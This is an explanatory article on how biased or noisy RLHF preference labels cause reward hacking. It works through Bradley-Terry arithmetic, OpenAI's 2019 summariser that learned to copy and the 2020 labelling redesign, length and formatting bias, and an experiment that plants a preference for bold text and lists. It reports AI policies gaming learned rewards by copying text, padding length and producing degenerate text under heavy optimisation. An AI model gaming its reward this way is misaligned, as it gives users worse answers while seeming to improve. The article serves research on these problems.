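# How Flawed Preference Labels Cause Reward Hacking, and the Labelling Practices Meant to Prevent It

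## How a preference label becomes a reward, and how a shortcut gets in

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it mostly where no answer key exists. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but it cannot tell which of two explanations is clearer, and a reader usually can. Lambert also points out, in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, that people can recognize the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves. The method starts with preference labels, each of which records that an annotator found one response to a prompt better than another. The annotator may be a paid contractor, a user or, in some projects, another AI model.

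If preference labels favour something easy to produce, such as length, agreement with the user or text copied from the source, the model can learn to produce more of it, which raises its score without improving its answers. Researchers call this reward hacking. An early OpenAI summariser, for example, learned to copy from the source. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) call the feature that earns the undeserved score a shortcut. On their account, the feature accompanies preferred responses in the training data but not elsewhere, so a reward that depends on it ranks responses wrongly there.

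### From a label to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training sequence that has since become standard. The team used it to turn GPT-3, an OpenAI model that only continued text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. They first trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with answers written by contractors. The result was the base policy ("policy" is the usual word for the model being trained). For about 33,000 prompts, contractors then ranked several of the model's responses from best to worst. Each ranking provides one preference label for every pair of responses in it. The team used these labels to train a second network, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Finally, the policy wrote responses to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them,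 and an algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

Annotators take no part in that final step. The reward model scores text that none of them has read, and whatever patterns it learned from their labels now shape the policy.

Best-of-N selection uses the reward model without changing the policy, which saves training compute. The policy writes N responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Other methods fit the policy directly to the labels, without a separate reward model. Ye and colleagues treat these methods as containing an implicit reward. Because the same formula connects that reward to the labels, a systematic pattern in the labels can affect it too.

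Turning preference labels into a reward discards a good deal of information. Annotators may record how strongly they prefer a response (Anthropic's early interface had an eight-point scale), but according to Lambert almost everyone reduces this to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The reward model then combines accuracy, tone, length and taste into one number. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace reward hacking to this compression. The number can go up for good reasons or bad ones, and under strong optimisation pressure the policy moves towards whatever raises it most easily, such as adding a paragraph instead of reasoning better.

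### From preferences to numbers

The formula that turns labels into scores goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking by paired comparison. It gives every response a reward r and ties the rewards to the labels like this:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Training fits the rewards that make the observed labels most probable. Only the gap between two rewards matters. For a single pair, if a share p of the labels favours response A, the gap is ln(p / (1 − p)). An even split gives a gap of 0, and an 80/20 split gives a gap of 1.39.

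*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) explains what the Bradley-Terry model assumes about annotators. The model assumes that each response has a fixed value, and that an annotator adds a personal bias to each value and picks the response with the higher total. It also assumes that the difference between the two biases varies randomly, following a bell-shaped (logistic) curve centred on zero.

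The assumption that matters most for shortcuts is that the curve is centred on zero. Errors that favour no particular feature are label noise, and the formula allows for them. If annotators instead favour the longer response by an average amount m, the labels have label bias. The centre of the curve then moves, and when A is the longer response, the probability that annotators prefer it becomes sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) + m). Training uses only the labels, so it adds m to A's reward as if A were better by that amount.

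The extra reward also spreads beyond A. Sun and colleagues note that a response typically appears in only one comparison, which is far too little data to estimate its value separately. The reward model has to base its predictions on what responses have in common, so when labels favour the same feature across thousands of pairs, the model learns to reward that feature.

For the policy, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work with an idealised formula. Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the result is:

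trained policy(y) ∝ base policy(y) × exp(β × r(y))

Here y is a response and β is the optimisation pressure. At β = 0 the policy doesn't change. As β grows, the policy moves further towards high-reward responses. For any two responses, training multiplies the odds of the higher-reward one over the other by exp(β × gap), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. (Many papers, including Ye and colleagues', use β for the strength of the penalty, which is the inverse, so a penalty of 0.1 corresponds to a pressure of 10.) In best-of-N selection, N sets the optimisation pressure. Real training only approximates the formula, and the figures that follow illustrate how labels affect the policy through it.

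### Random errors

Suppose that 80% of careful readers would prefer A to B, and that lapses of attention reverse 20% of the labels at random. The share of labels favouring A is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75 but keeps its sign, so best-of-N selection still picks A over B. If the base policy writes the two equally often, the trained policy at β = 10 writes A more than 99.9% of the time, with or without the errors. Sun and colleagues argue on similar grounds that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly.

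Anyone who knows the error rate can correct for the errors on average, without knowing which labels are wrong. Here, (0.68 − 0.20) / (1 − 2 × 0.20) recovers the true 0.80. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a training method based on this principle and assumes that error rates of 5% to 20% cover most real annotation. At 50% the correction divides by zero, because the labels then carry no information. Bias can't be corrected in a similar way unless one already knows which feature the labels favour and by how much.

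Noise can still do harm. Real errors are not spread evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that annotators disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, and that reward models tend to memorise the erroneous patterns. Noise also shrinks large gaps proportionally more than small ones. With 20% of labels reversed, the gap for a quality difference that 99% of readers agree on falls from 4.60 to 1.35, while the gap for a slight 55/45 preference for some stylistic feature falls only from 0.20 to 0.12. This reduces the quality gap from 23 times the stylistic gap to 11 times.

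Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, saw similar damage in simulated robots. When they reversed 10% of the preference labels, one of several kinds of noise they tried, the reward models still ranked unseen pairs accurately, but the robots trained on them performed much worse. These were small networks controlling robot arms, so the effect may differ in size for language models, but the experiment is evidence that noise does more than increase the number of labels needed.

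### A small bias under pressure

Now suppose two responses are equally good, but only one has some feature, such as a bulleted list. If 55% of labels favour the list, the gap is ln(55/45), or 0.20. This is about a seventh of the gap in the first example, and it is hard to spot by eye because a 55 to 45 split in a sample of 100 such pairs could easily arise by chance. Under the idealised formula, a gap of 0.20 gives the following shares of responses with a list.

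| Optimisation pressure β | Half of base responses have the feature | 1% of base responses have it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 55% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 88% | 7% |
| 20 | 98% | 36% |

At β = 1 the policy reproduces the annotators' 55% preference for lists. Above that it exaggerates the preference, because each additional unit of pressure multiplies the odds of a list by 55/45. With enough pressure, the model almost always writes lists, even though only a slight majority of annotators' choices favored them. The right-hand column shows that a feature the base policy hardly ever produces takes much more pressure to spread. Shapira and colleagues prove a general condition for this kind of growth in sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong.

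Best-of-N selection can have an even stronger effect. If half the responses have the list and their rewards are otherwise identical, the winner lacks the list only when all N responses lack it. With N = 4, 94% of winners have the list, whether the preference for it is 51% or 55%. In practice, responses also differ in quality, so a small bonus for the list changes the winner only when the rewards are close.

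Collecting more labels of the same sort does not correct a consistent bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, imagine that annotators make a fifth of the labels under stress, and that stress raises their preference for a comforting answer by 15 percentage points. An even split becomes 53/47, which gives a reward gap of 0.12. At β = 20, that gap multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by 11. A larger dataset would only measure the 53% more exactly. It would also be less informative than its size suggests, because annotators share working conditions. In one of the paper's calculations, with annotators in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The paper states that its numbers are hypothetical, and nobody has yet measured whether stress shifts preference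 labels like this, but the arithmetic holds for any steady shift, whatever its cause.

### Falling back on a cue

Annotators who cannot or do not weigh the content still have to choose, and a response's length stands out. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of behavioural research to argue that people often answer without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever stands out, and that time pressure encourages snap judgments.

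In an example where the shorter answer is better, labellers choose it 90% of the time when careful and always choose the longer one when hurried. If a share c of the labels is careful, the better answer wins 0.9 × c of its comparisons. When c is below about 56%, this is less than half and the reward favours the worse answer. With equal numbers of careful and hurried labels, the better answer wins 45% of the time and the reward gap is −0.20, the same size as in the previous example but with the opposite sign. At β = 10, a base policy that writes both answers equally often therefore ends up writing the worse one 88% of the time.

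Data like this can look acceptable overall. Suppose the longer answer is better on half the prompts and the shorter one on the other half. If careful annotators supply half the labels, 95% of labels are right where the longer answer is better and 45% where the shorter one is, so 70% are right overall. Random errors at the same overall rate would still have left most labels favoring the better answer in both cases. Measuring agreement between annotators would not expose the problem either, because two hurried annotators always agree, while two careful ones agree only 82% of the time.

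*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that when labels come from people with different habits, and the data doesn't record who had which, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by how often it beats the others across all voters, so a hurried choice counts as much as a careful one.

### Three origins of a shortcut

The examples show how a feature gains reward but don't explain why the labels favour it. There are three different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

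The most familiar flaw in a preference label is an annotator's mistake. The annotator overlooks an error or assumes that a confident answer is a knowledgeable one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fluent but wrong answers among the common sources of error in preference data, and recommends fact-checking and expert labels to counter them. A label is a mistake if the annotator would change it, given time and the facts.

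Sometimes, though, the guidelines leave a criterion open to interpretation. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. Each can apply their own reading consistently. If most of a team takes "helpful" to mean "thorough", the reward will favour long answers. Rechecking the labels will reveal no mistakes, because nobody had decided how much extra length a gain in thoroughness would justify.

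A shortcut can also arise when every label is correct, if some feature accompanies quality in the pairs that annotators see. Tien and colleagues again give the clearest demonstration, because they computed their labels from a known true reward. In one task, a simulated robot had to bring a spoon to a patient's mouth. Most of the recorded attempts approached from the front, where moving the spoon further back also moved it nearer the mouth, and the reward model learned to reward moving it back. The model ranked 97.6% of unseen pairs correctly, but the policy trained on it carried the spoon towards the head and even behind it. That policy succeeded in 60% of trials, against 99% for a policy trained on the true reward. Labelling each pair more carefully would not have prevented this, because the data lacked attempts in which moving the spoon back did not bring it nearer the mouth.

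With text, it is often hard to tell whether a shortcut comes from mistaken labels or correct ones. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of human quality judgments, the better responses were also much longer by construction. Under one assumption about length, roughly two thirds of the annotators' above-chance preference for the better responses was associated with length. The study does not call this a bias, which is reasonable because a fuller answer may be better for being fuller. The labels might contain mistakes about length, or they might be right and still teach a reward model to reward length itself.

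The usual labelling practices address different origins of flawed labels. Written guidelines address points left open by telling annotators in advance what to prefer and what to penalise. Randomising the order of responses addresses one particular mistake, choosing a response because of its position, by preventing it from consistently favouring the same kind of response. Measuring agreement between annotators helps to find both careless mistakes and open points, because either can make people differ, but it misses mistakes that everyone shares. Adjudication settles disputes through further labels, discussion or a senior colleague's decision. It corrects individual mistakes and can reveal points that the guidelines left open.

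Using prompts from real use addresses features that merely accompany quality, because the pairs then come from the kind of situation the policy will have to work in. Audits of finished data look for features that the labels favour, whichever of the three origins those features have. Someone still has to judge whether each feature found is a fault or part of what makes the response good.

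## The summariser that learned to copy: OpenAI's experiments of 2019 and 2020

OpenAI's copying summariser is worth studying closely because much the same team repeated the experiment a year later with a very different labelling process, and the new model did not end up mostly copying. The evidence partly supports crediting the better labels, but the team changed several other things at the same time.

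### Choosing the best of four summaries

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, on four tasks. Two involved continuing a passage of fiction in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, and 5,000 labels were enough. The other two were summarising tasks, and each took up to 60,000 labels. One used Reddit posts that included the writer's own short summary, usually marked TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"). The other used CNN and Daily Mail news articles, with the highlights published alongside each article as the human-written reference summary.

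For each label, an annotator read a text and picked the best of four summaries. Offering four at once yields more comparisons for the time spent reading the text. OpenAI trained the reward model on these choices using the Bradley-Terry formula, extended to four options.

The annotators worked for Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and their written instructions were short. A good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own. A bad one included information that was not in the text or, for news, quotations that did not appear there word for word. The instructions did not mention copying. The researchers also labelled about 100 comparisons themselves and gave them to the annotators as examples.

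The team collected labels online, while the policy was training. A reward model trained only on the original model's summaries may inaccurately score those of a policy that has since changed, so the team kept sending the current policy's summaries to annotators and retrained the reward model 19 times during the run. Scale therefore had to return labels very quickly.

To check quality, Scale first taught the task to a few trusted annotators and collected items on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these benchmark items into its freelancers' work and removed freelancers who did badly on them. This catches careless individuals but is poorly suited to catching a habit many annotators share. If the trusted annotators had the habit too, it would become part of the benchmark, and the filter would favour freelancers who shared it. The benchmark summaries also came from the original model,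 so as the policy changed, they looked less and less like the summaries the freelancers were labelling.

### What the model did

The trained policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. It was selective about where it copied from, as its news summaries began with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:". Ziegler and colleagues do not attribute this skill to the reward model, because the original GPT-2 also skipped such openings.

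Annotators liked the result. For each comparison in the table below, three annotators judged summaries of 1,024 texts, and the majority decided.

| Opponent of the copying policy | Copying policy wins, Reddit | Copying policy wins, news |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate the reference summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The imitating model, further trained on 60,000 preference labels | 80% | 74% |
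| Human-written reference summary | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |

The last row shows that annotators slightly preferred a rule that takes one line of code to the copying policy, even after the policy's long training run and 60,000 labels. ROUGE, an automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with the reference, also ranked the copying policy below the model that simply imitated the references.

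A fairly small preference for copied text could have produced this. The team scaled the rewards to a standard deviation of 1 across the original model's outputs. For news, they set the penalty for moving away from that model at 0.1, which is an optimisation pressure of 10 in the idealised formula. If copying raised the reward by 0.2, that pressure would multiply the odds of a copied summary by about 7. For Reddit, where the penalty was only 0.03, the same increase would multiply them by several hundred. The 0.2 is only an illustration, and the team's training fell well short of the theoretical optimum in a test where they could calculate it.

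### Easy accuracy or a quick check

The first of Ziegler and colleagues' two explanations for the copying is that it is the easiest way to be accurate. They read 30 summaries per model and dataset and counted those whose claims were all supported by the source. The copying policy scored 26 out of 30 on Reddit and 29 on news, while the original GPT-2 scored 6 on each. The imitating model scored 8 and 19, and adding preference training raised this to 11 and 20. These models paraphrased, but they swapped names or merged separate sentences into false statements. The original model sometimes copied, and those summaries were accurate, so training reinforced copying.

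On this account, the annotators may have made no mistakes. In the pairs they saw, copied summaries tended to be more accurate, and the annotators were following their instructions when they chose a copied summary over a false one. The researchers wanted summaries in the model's own words, but nobody had told the annotators how much accuracy to give up for that.

The other explanation is that annotators looked for copying because it was quick to check. Finding a summary's sentences in the source takes much less effort than judging whether a paraphrase is faithful and covers the main points. An annotator who relies on this check will reject a good paraphrase along with a bad one. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2*, a public account of the work, mentions both explanations in a single sentence without favouring either.

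As evidence for the quick check, the researchers point out that annotators strongly preferred both the copying policy and the first three sentences of the source to summaries written by people. The easy-accuracy explanation doesn't obviously account for this, since a person's summary should also be accurate. But the researchers' argument depends on the human summaries being good, and many were not. One Reddit user had summarised a long, thoughtful post about a musician as "Emma music gud yes very love magic", and an annotator would have been right to prefer almost any other summary.

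For news, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) weakens the argument further. Its annotators were much more carefully trained, but they also preferred the first three sentences to the reference summaries. The researchers examined 143 of these judgments and found 20 in which the annotator had scored the first three sentences at least three points higher on a seven-point scale. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point, probably because the highlights were written for someone who had already seen the headline, and ten contained information that was not in the article. The researchers concluded that the annotators' judgments were reasonable, so the 2019 annotators could have preferred copied news without having a bad habit.

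The case for a quick check is stronger on Reddit. In 2019, the first three sentences of a post beat its writer's summary 97% of the time. In 2020, simple copying rules did poorly with annotators. The larger reward model trained on their labels scored the writer's summary above the first two sentences 74% of the time, and above the first three 56% of the time. Some of the difference arose because the 2020 team had removed writers' summaries that were very short or otherwise poor, but this seems unlikely to account for all of it.

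### How annotators differed from the researchers

In a comparison in the paper's appendix, five annotators and two of the researchers labelled the same 100 items for the cheerful-continuation task and for Reddit summaries. The table shows the probability that two people picked the same option out of four. Its last row is calculated from the other figures.

| Who is compared | Cheerful continuations | Reddit summaries |
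|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |
| A researcher and an annotator | 44% | 38% |
| Two annotators | 38% | 46% |
| Two annotators, if they differed from researchers only by random errors | 35% | 30% |

If annotators judge as the researchers do in a share k of cases and otherwise pick at random, a researcher and an annotator will agree less often than two researchers, because the annotator sometimes guesses. Two annotators will agree even less often, because both sometimes guess. Agreement above the 25% expected by chance is k times the researchers' level for a researcher and an annotator, and k² times that level for two annotators.

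The continuation task fits a model of independent random errors well. Researchers agreed with each other 37 points above chance and researcher-annotator pairs agreed 19 points above chance, so k is about 0.51. The prediction for two annotators is 25 + 0.51² × 37, or about 35%, close to the observed 38%. For Reddit summaries, k is 0.36 and the prediction is 30%, but annotators agreed 46% of the time. They agreed with each other more than with the researchers, which independent random errors can't produce at any error rate. Something must have pulled the annotators' choices in the same direction, away from the researchers'.

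A shared habit such as checking for copying would produce that pattern, but the habit might equally have been a taste for longer summaries or a different idea of what a summary is for. The figures also don't show that the researchers were right and the annotators wrong. The margins of error are 5 points on the 38% and 2 points on the 46%, so the reversal alone could be chance, though the distance from 30% is harder to dismiss. All 100 items came from the original GPT-2, before any copying policy existed, so they can show only what habits annotators brought to the task, not how they later judged copied summaries.

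The paper also reports its agreement figures inconsistently. The main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and annotators on the two tasks, while the appendix gives the same figures for pairs of annotators. The appendix is more detailed, listing every pairing with margins of error, but the argument for a shared habit depends on the appendix being correct.

### The labelling process of 2020

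Stiennon and colleagues took the 2019 result as a sign that annotators and researchers had meant different things by a good summary, and redesigned the process so that the two groups would agree. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They hired a few annotators for a trial, discussed the cases where they disagreed, and only then wrote instructions for a larger group.

New annotators, from the freelance platform Upwork and two labelling companies, went through a paid training stage. They all labelled the same set of summaries, and for some comparisons they were immediately shown which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers' labels often enough. It paid annotators by the hour, which removed one reason to rely on quick checks, although the minimum speed still somewhat limited how careful they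 could be.

For the main batches of labels, annotators had to write down what they thought each summary meant before they saw the post. The team introduced this step to expose ambiguities that a reader who already knows the post would miss. It also kept annotators from starting with a search for copied sentences, because they had no post to compare the summary with, and it exposed copied text that didn't work as a summary. In one published example, a worker had failed to give her boss her schedule and wanted to know how to make amends. The first two sentences of her post gave only her age, her boss's age and that she had two jobs. An annotator scored those sentences, as a summary, 7 out of 7 for accuracy and 3 overall.

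Annotators then compared the summaries on a nine-point scale that recorded their confidence. Between 10% and 20% of each annotator's items came from a shared pool, so the team could see who disagreed with whom and show annotators these cases. The researchers also labelled some items to keep measuring reference agreement. They answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and occasionally discussed disagreements by video call. They dismissed the weakest annotators as the project went on.

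Annotators' standards can also drift over months of work. In 2019 the team at first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but the scores shifted during training as annotators got used to the policy's new outputs. In 2020 most batches included comparisons between reference summaries and those of a model trained only to imitate such summaries. If annotators began to favour one side more than before, their standards had probably changed, but the rate stayed roughly constant. This check can detect only changes in standards, so it would miss a habit that annotators had from the start.

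The team also switched from collecting labels online to collecting them in batches. With online collection, some of a poor annotator's labels might already have trained the reward model by the time Scale identified that person, and the team often noticed problems only after a run had ended. Now it sent out a large set of comparisons, checked the labels that came back, and then trained a new reward model on everything collected so far. Online collection had seemed necessary in 2019, when the resulting policy beat one trained only on labels for the original model's summaries in about 65% of comparisons on each dataset. Labels collected in batches still covered the policy's newer behaviour.

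The published excerpt of the instructions contains no rule against copying. Annotators had to consider whether a summary captured the essence of the post, then whether it was clear, accurate, true to the post's purpose, concise and similar in style, giving more weight to the earlier criteria.

### What happened to agreement and to copying

In 2020, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points), so the two rates are indistinguishable. These were choices between two summaries, where chance agreement is 50%, so the rates can't be compared directly with those from 2019. On a scale where chance is 0% and perfect agreement is 100%, researchers' agreement with each other was about the same in both years, at 48% in 2019 and 46% in 2020, while agreement between researchers and annotators rose from 17% to 54%. The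 2020 calculation left out comparisons on which either person was indifferent. This inflates agreement somewhat, but the exclusion applies to both rates.

The order of the figures also changed. On the same kind of comparison, annotators agreed with each other only 69% of the time, less often than they agreed with the researchers. We would expect this if annotators shared the researchers' standard but made errors of their own.

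The 77% figure comes from comparing summaries by a model that had not yet trained on preference labels, much like the agreement figures of 2019. The estimate for the whole set of training labels is 73%. It falls to about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons, which are between two summaries by the same trained policy. On those comparisons, the researchers agreed with each other only about 65% of the time, or about 95% if they had discussed them first. Agreement with the researchers can't be a much better standard than the researchers' own judgments, which came from a small group with a particular idea of a good summary. The team doubts that researchers' labels are the right standard for tasks where people disagree about what a model ought to do.

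Copying did not come to dominate the summaries. The team measured the share of a summary's two-word sequences that also occur in the post. With preference training, this overlap fell from 49% to 46% for the larger of its two models (6.7 billion parameters) and rose from 49% to 53% for the smaller (1.3 billion). This is a looser measure than the whole-sentence copying of 2019, but neither change resembles the earlier collapse.

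The new annotators had not learned to dislike copying, either. When comparing two summaries from the smaller model before it underwent preference training, they chose the one with more overlap with the source 58% of the time, compared with 62% for the researchers. The standard they were meant to learn therefore included a mild preference for text close to the source, presumably because a weak model's paraphrases are so often wrong. When both summaries came from the fully trained larger model, annotators chose the one with more overlap 53% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from an even split.

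### Whether the labels made the difference

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* lists four advances on the earlier work: larger models, more feedback data, close monitoring of agreement, and frequent feedback to annotators. The additional data probably does not explain why the copying stopped, because the 2020 dataset contains 64,832 two-way comparisons and the 2019 policies had already learned from 60,000 four-way ones. The other three changes are harder to rule out.

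The starting model is the strongest alternative to better labels as an explanation for the drop in copying. In 2020 every policy began as a model already trained to imitate reference summaries. Ziegler and colleagues had tried the same thing in 2019 with the old instructions and labelling process, and copied sentences made up 6% of the output for Reddit and 30% for news, compared with 71% and 98% without the supervised start. A supervised start was therefore enough to prevent most of the copying, even without better labels.

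Why it worked is less clear. Before preference training, the imitating model reproduced the first three words of the source about as often as the original GPT-2 did, 1.5% against 1.3% on Reddit and 9% against 10% on news. These similar rates count against the obvious explanation, that imitation had taught the model not to copy and so left preference training little copying to reinforce. After preference training, the model that had first learned by imitation copied much less often than the one that had not, 8% against 28% on Reddit and 17% against 78% on news.

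The supervised start did not change what annotators wanted, however. They preferred the copying policy to the paraphrasing one in 80% of Reddit comparisons and 74% of news comparisons. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each policy, they found 26 accurate ones from the copying policy and 11 from the other. It is hard to say the annotators were wrong, since with GPT-2 they often had to choose between an accurate copy and a false paraphrase.

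Larger models changed that choice. Both 2020 models were bigger than GPT-2, and the larger one had almost nine times as many parameters. When a model can paraphrase without inventing facts, copying has less of an advantage, and careful annotators have more reason to reward paraphrasing. The team also dropped news from its training data because copying the opening of a news article works so well. This removed the setting in which copying had reached 98%, and the team used news only to test the finished models. Summaries also had to fit within 48 tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 75, which left less room for whole sentences.

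The new process clearly brought annotators' judgements closer to the researchers', but how much this contributed to the end of copying is unknown, because nobody trained the 2020 models on labels from the 2019 process. That experiment would have been expensive, as the new labels had already taken thousands of hours of annotators' time. The new process may have mattered most in combination with the better models, since a policy gains little from writing good paraphrases if annotators don't make the effort to tell them from bad ones.

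One result from 2020 seems to count against the emphasis on agreement. Stiennon and colleagues tried leaving out the labels of annotators who agreed less with others, and the reward model did not improve. Leaving out labels that annotators had given with low confidence made it worse. This makes sense if the remaining disagreements were mostly random errors, because the discarded labels would still have carried information. The result provides little evidence about the value of selecting and training annotators, because everyone in the dataset had already been selected and trained. The test also scored reward models on labels from the same group of annotators, so it could not have detected a habit that all of them shared.

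### Shortcuts that the new process left in place

About two thirds of the Reddit posts in the 2020 dataset are about relationships, and their writers usually want advice, so a summary is often better if it ends with a question. To test whether the reward models favoured such a question even where it didn't belong, the team added "What should I do?" to reference summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories. The smaller reward model preferred the version with the question 66% of the time, and the larger one only 25% of the time. The smaller model could have learned this preference even if the annotators made no mistakes, because the question went with good summaries in most of the training data and the exceptions were too rare to correct it.

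Strong optimisation still produced nonsense. The team trained several policies against an earlier reward model, each with a smaller penalty for moving away from the starting point. Light training improved the summaries. With further training, the predicted quality kept rising but annotators liked the summaries less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. The most heavily trained policy turned nearly every post into the same garbled complaint about someone who "stubbornly postponees" something, often followed by "pls halp". These pleas may be an exaggerated form of the request for advice, though the team did not test that. Careful labelling could hardly have prevented them, because the summaries that annotators had compared looked nothing like this.

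The team examined length most closely. Its trained policies wrote longer summaries than the references, close to the 48-token limit, and annotators tended to prefer longer ones. To separate length from other qualities, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted the annotators' choice from the two policies being compared and the ratio of their summaries' lengths. When they set the lengths equal in the model, the larger policy's predicted win rate against the reference summaries was about 65%, down from about 70%. Length also accounted for about a third of that policy's advantage over the model that had only learned to imitate references.

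Some of that advantage is legitimate, because a longer summary can cover more of the post. But the reward model gave length more weight than the annotators did. The team had annotators make small improvements to existing summaries and asked other annotators to choose between the old and new versions. When the new version was longer, annotators chose it 89% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher equally often. When the new version was shorter, annotators still chose it 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only about two thirds of the time.

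## Length and formatting: how a small skew in the labels grows

Length has become the best-studied shortcut since OpenAI's work on summaries, partly because it is easy to count. Researchers can measure it in the labels, the reward model's scores and the policy's output, and so follow a single bias through training.

### The skew in the labels

A simple way to measure the skew is to calculate the share of labels that always choosing the longer response would reproduce. Random guessing would reproduce half. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of 57.1% for Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two AI models, and 57.7% for PRISM, another collection of human preferences. The figures come from a 2025 study by Findeis and colleagues, in which an AI annotator was able to apply the rule to over 96% of the pairs in each dataset.

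In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found much the same in older data. The rule reproduced 55.7% of the labels in WebGPT, a set of human judgments on long answers to open-ended questions, and 59.6% in a dataset of technical answers from Stack Exchange, where the label goes to the answer with more upvotes. It reproduced the most, 63.1%, in RLCD, where an AI model wrote both responses, one of them under an instruction such as to be unhelpful, and the label goes to the other. No human judged those responses, so annotators' tastes can't be the only source of the skew.

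In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern for formatting in nearly 50,000 Arena votes. Winning responses contained more bold text, lists and exclamation marks than losing ones, and they were also longer, averaging 192 words against 160. GPT-4, which many projects use as an annotator, usually had the same preferences more strongly. Unlike people, it also favoured emojis and links.

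In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 57% share corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.28. But if two responses differed only in length, and the base policy wrote them equally often, the idealised policy at an optimisation pressure of 10 would write the longer one 94% of the time.

### How much of the gain was length

Singhal and colleagues studied how the skew carried into training. For each dataset, they trained a reward model on the labels and then trained a policy against it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. All the models were built on Llama-7B, a small open model from Meta. The trained policies scored higher and wrote longer responses than the models they started from.

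To separate the two changes, the team grouped responses by length into 20-token bands and measured the gain in reward within each band. If training had improved the answers in ways unrelated to length, responses of a given length should have scored higher than before.

| Dataset | Labels favouring the longer response | Average tokens before and after training | Share of reward gain left at equal length |
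|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59 → 94 | 27% |

On WebGPT, the total reward gain was 0.82, but only 0.02 (2%) remained when responses of similar length were compared. The 2% is unreliable because responses from before and after training hardly overlapped in length, so the team repeated the experiment with three times the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The share rose to 15%, but the total gain was much smaller.

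Answers grew most on WebGPT, the dataset with the mildest skew. Stack Exchange answers had little room to grow because they were already close to the length limit. The datasets also differed in how much the reward model could learn from them besides length, and a reward model that learns little else will mostly reward length. The reward model predicted 80% of held-out labels on RLCD and 70% on Stack Exchange, but only 61.5% on WebGPT, not much better than always picking the longer answer.

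These results don't prove that the extra words were padding, since a response that gained a useful paragraph would also count as a gain from length. In their next experiment, Singhal and colleagues discarded the reward model and rewarded the policy only for approaching a target length. AI judges, used in place of people, preferred the resulting policy to the starting one in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack Exchange and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained on the learned reward models had similar win rates of 58%, 58% and 63%.

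The judges may have preferred long answers themselves, but that wouldn't explain the whole result. On WebGPT, the length-only policy's responses averaged 118 tokens. The longest of eight responses from the starting policy averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. The researchers suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting policy kept the length-only policy from repeating itself, so it added description instead. If so, some of the added length was useful. The result reflects worse on the reward models, which were no more useful than a word count despite being trained on thousands of labels.

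### Planting a preference for bold text and lists

Zhang and colleagues tested how little biased data it takes to bias a reward model. They started with UltraFeedback, a public dataset labelled by GPT-4, and deleted every pair in which a response contained bold text or a list. They then took formatted responses from several models, made a copy of each without the formatting, and labelled the formatted version as better. They mixed a few of these pairs into the cleaned data, trained a reward model on it, and tested the model on 200 other such pairs for each format. A neutral model would favour the formatted version half the time.

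| Planted pairs, as a share of the cleaned data | Bold version favoured | List version favoured |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

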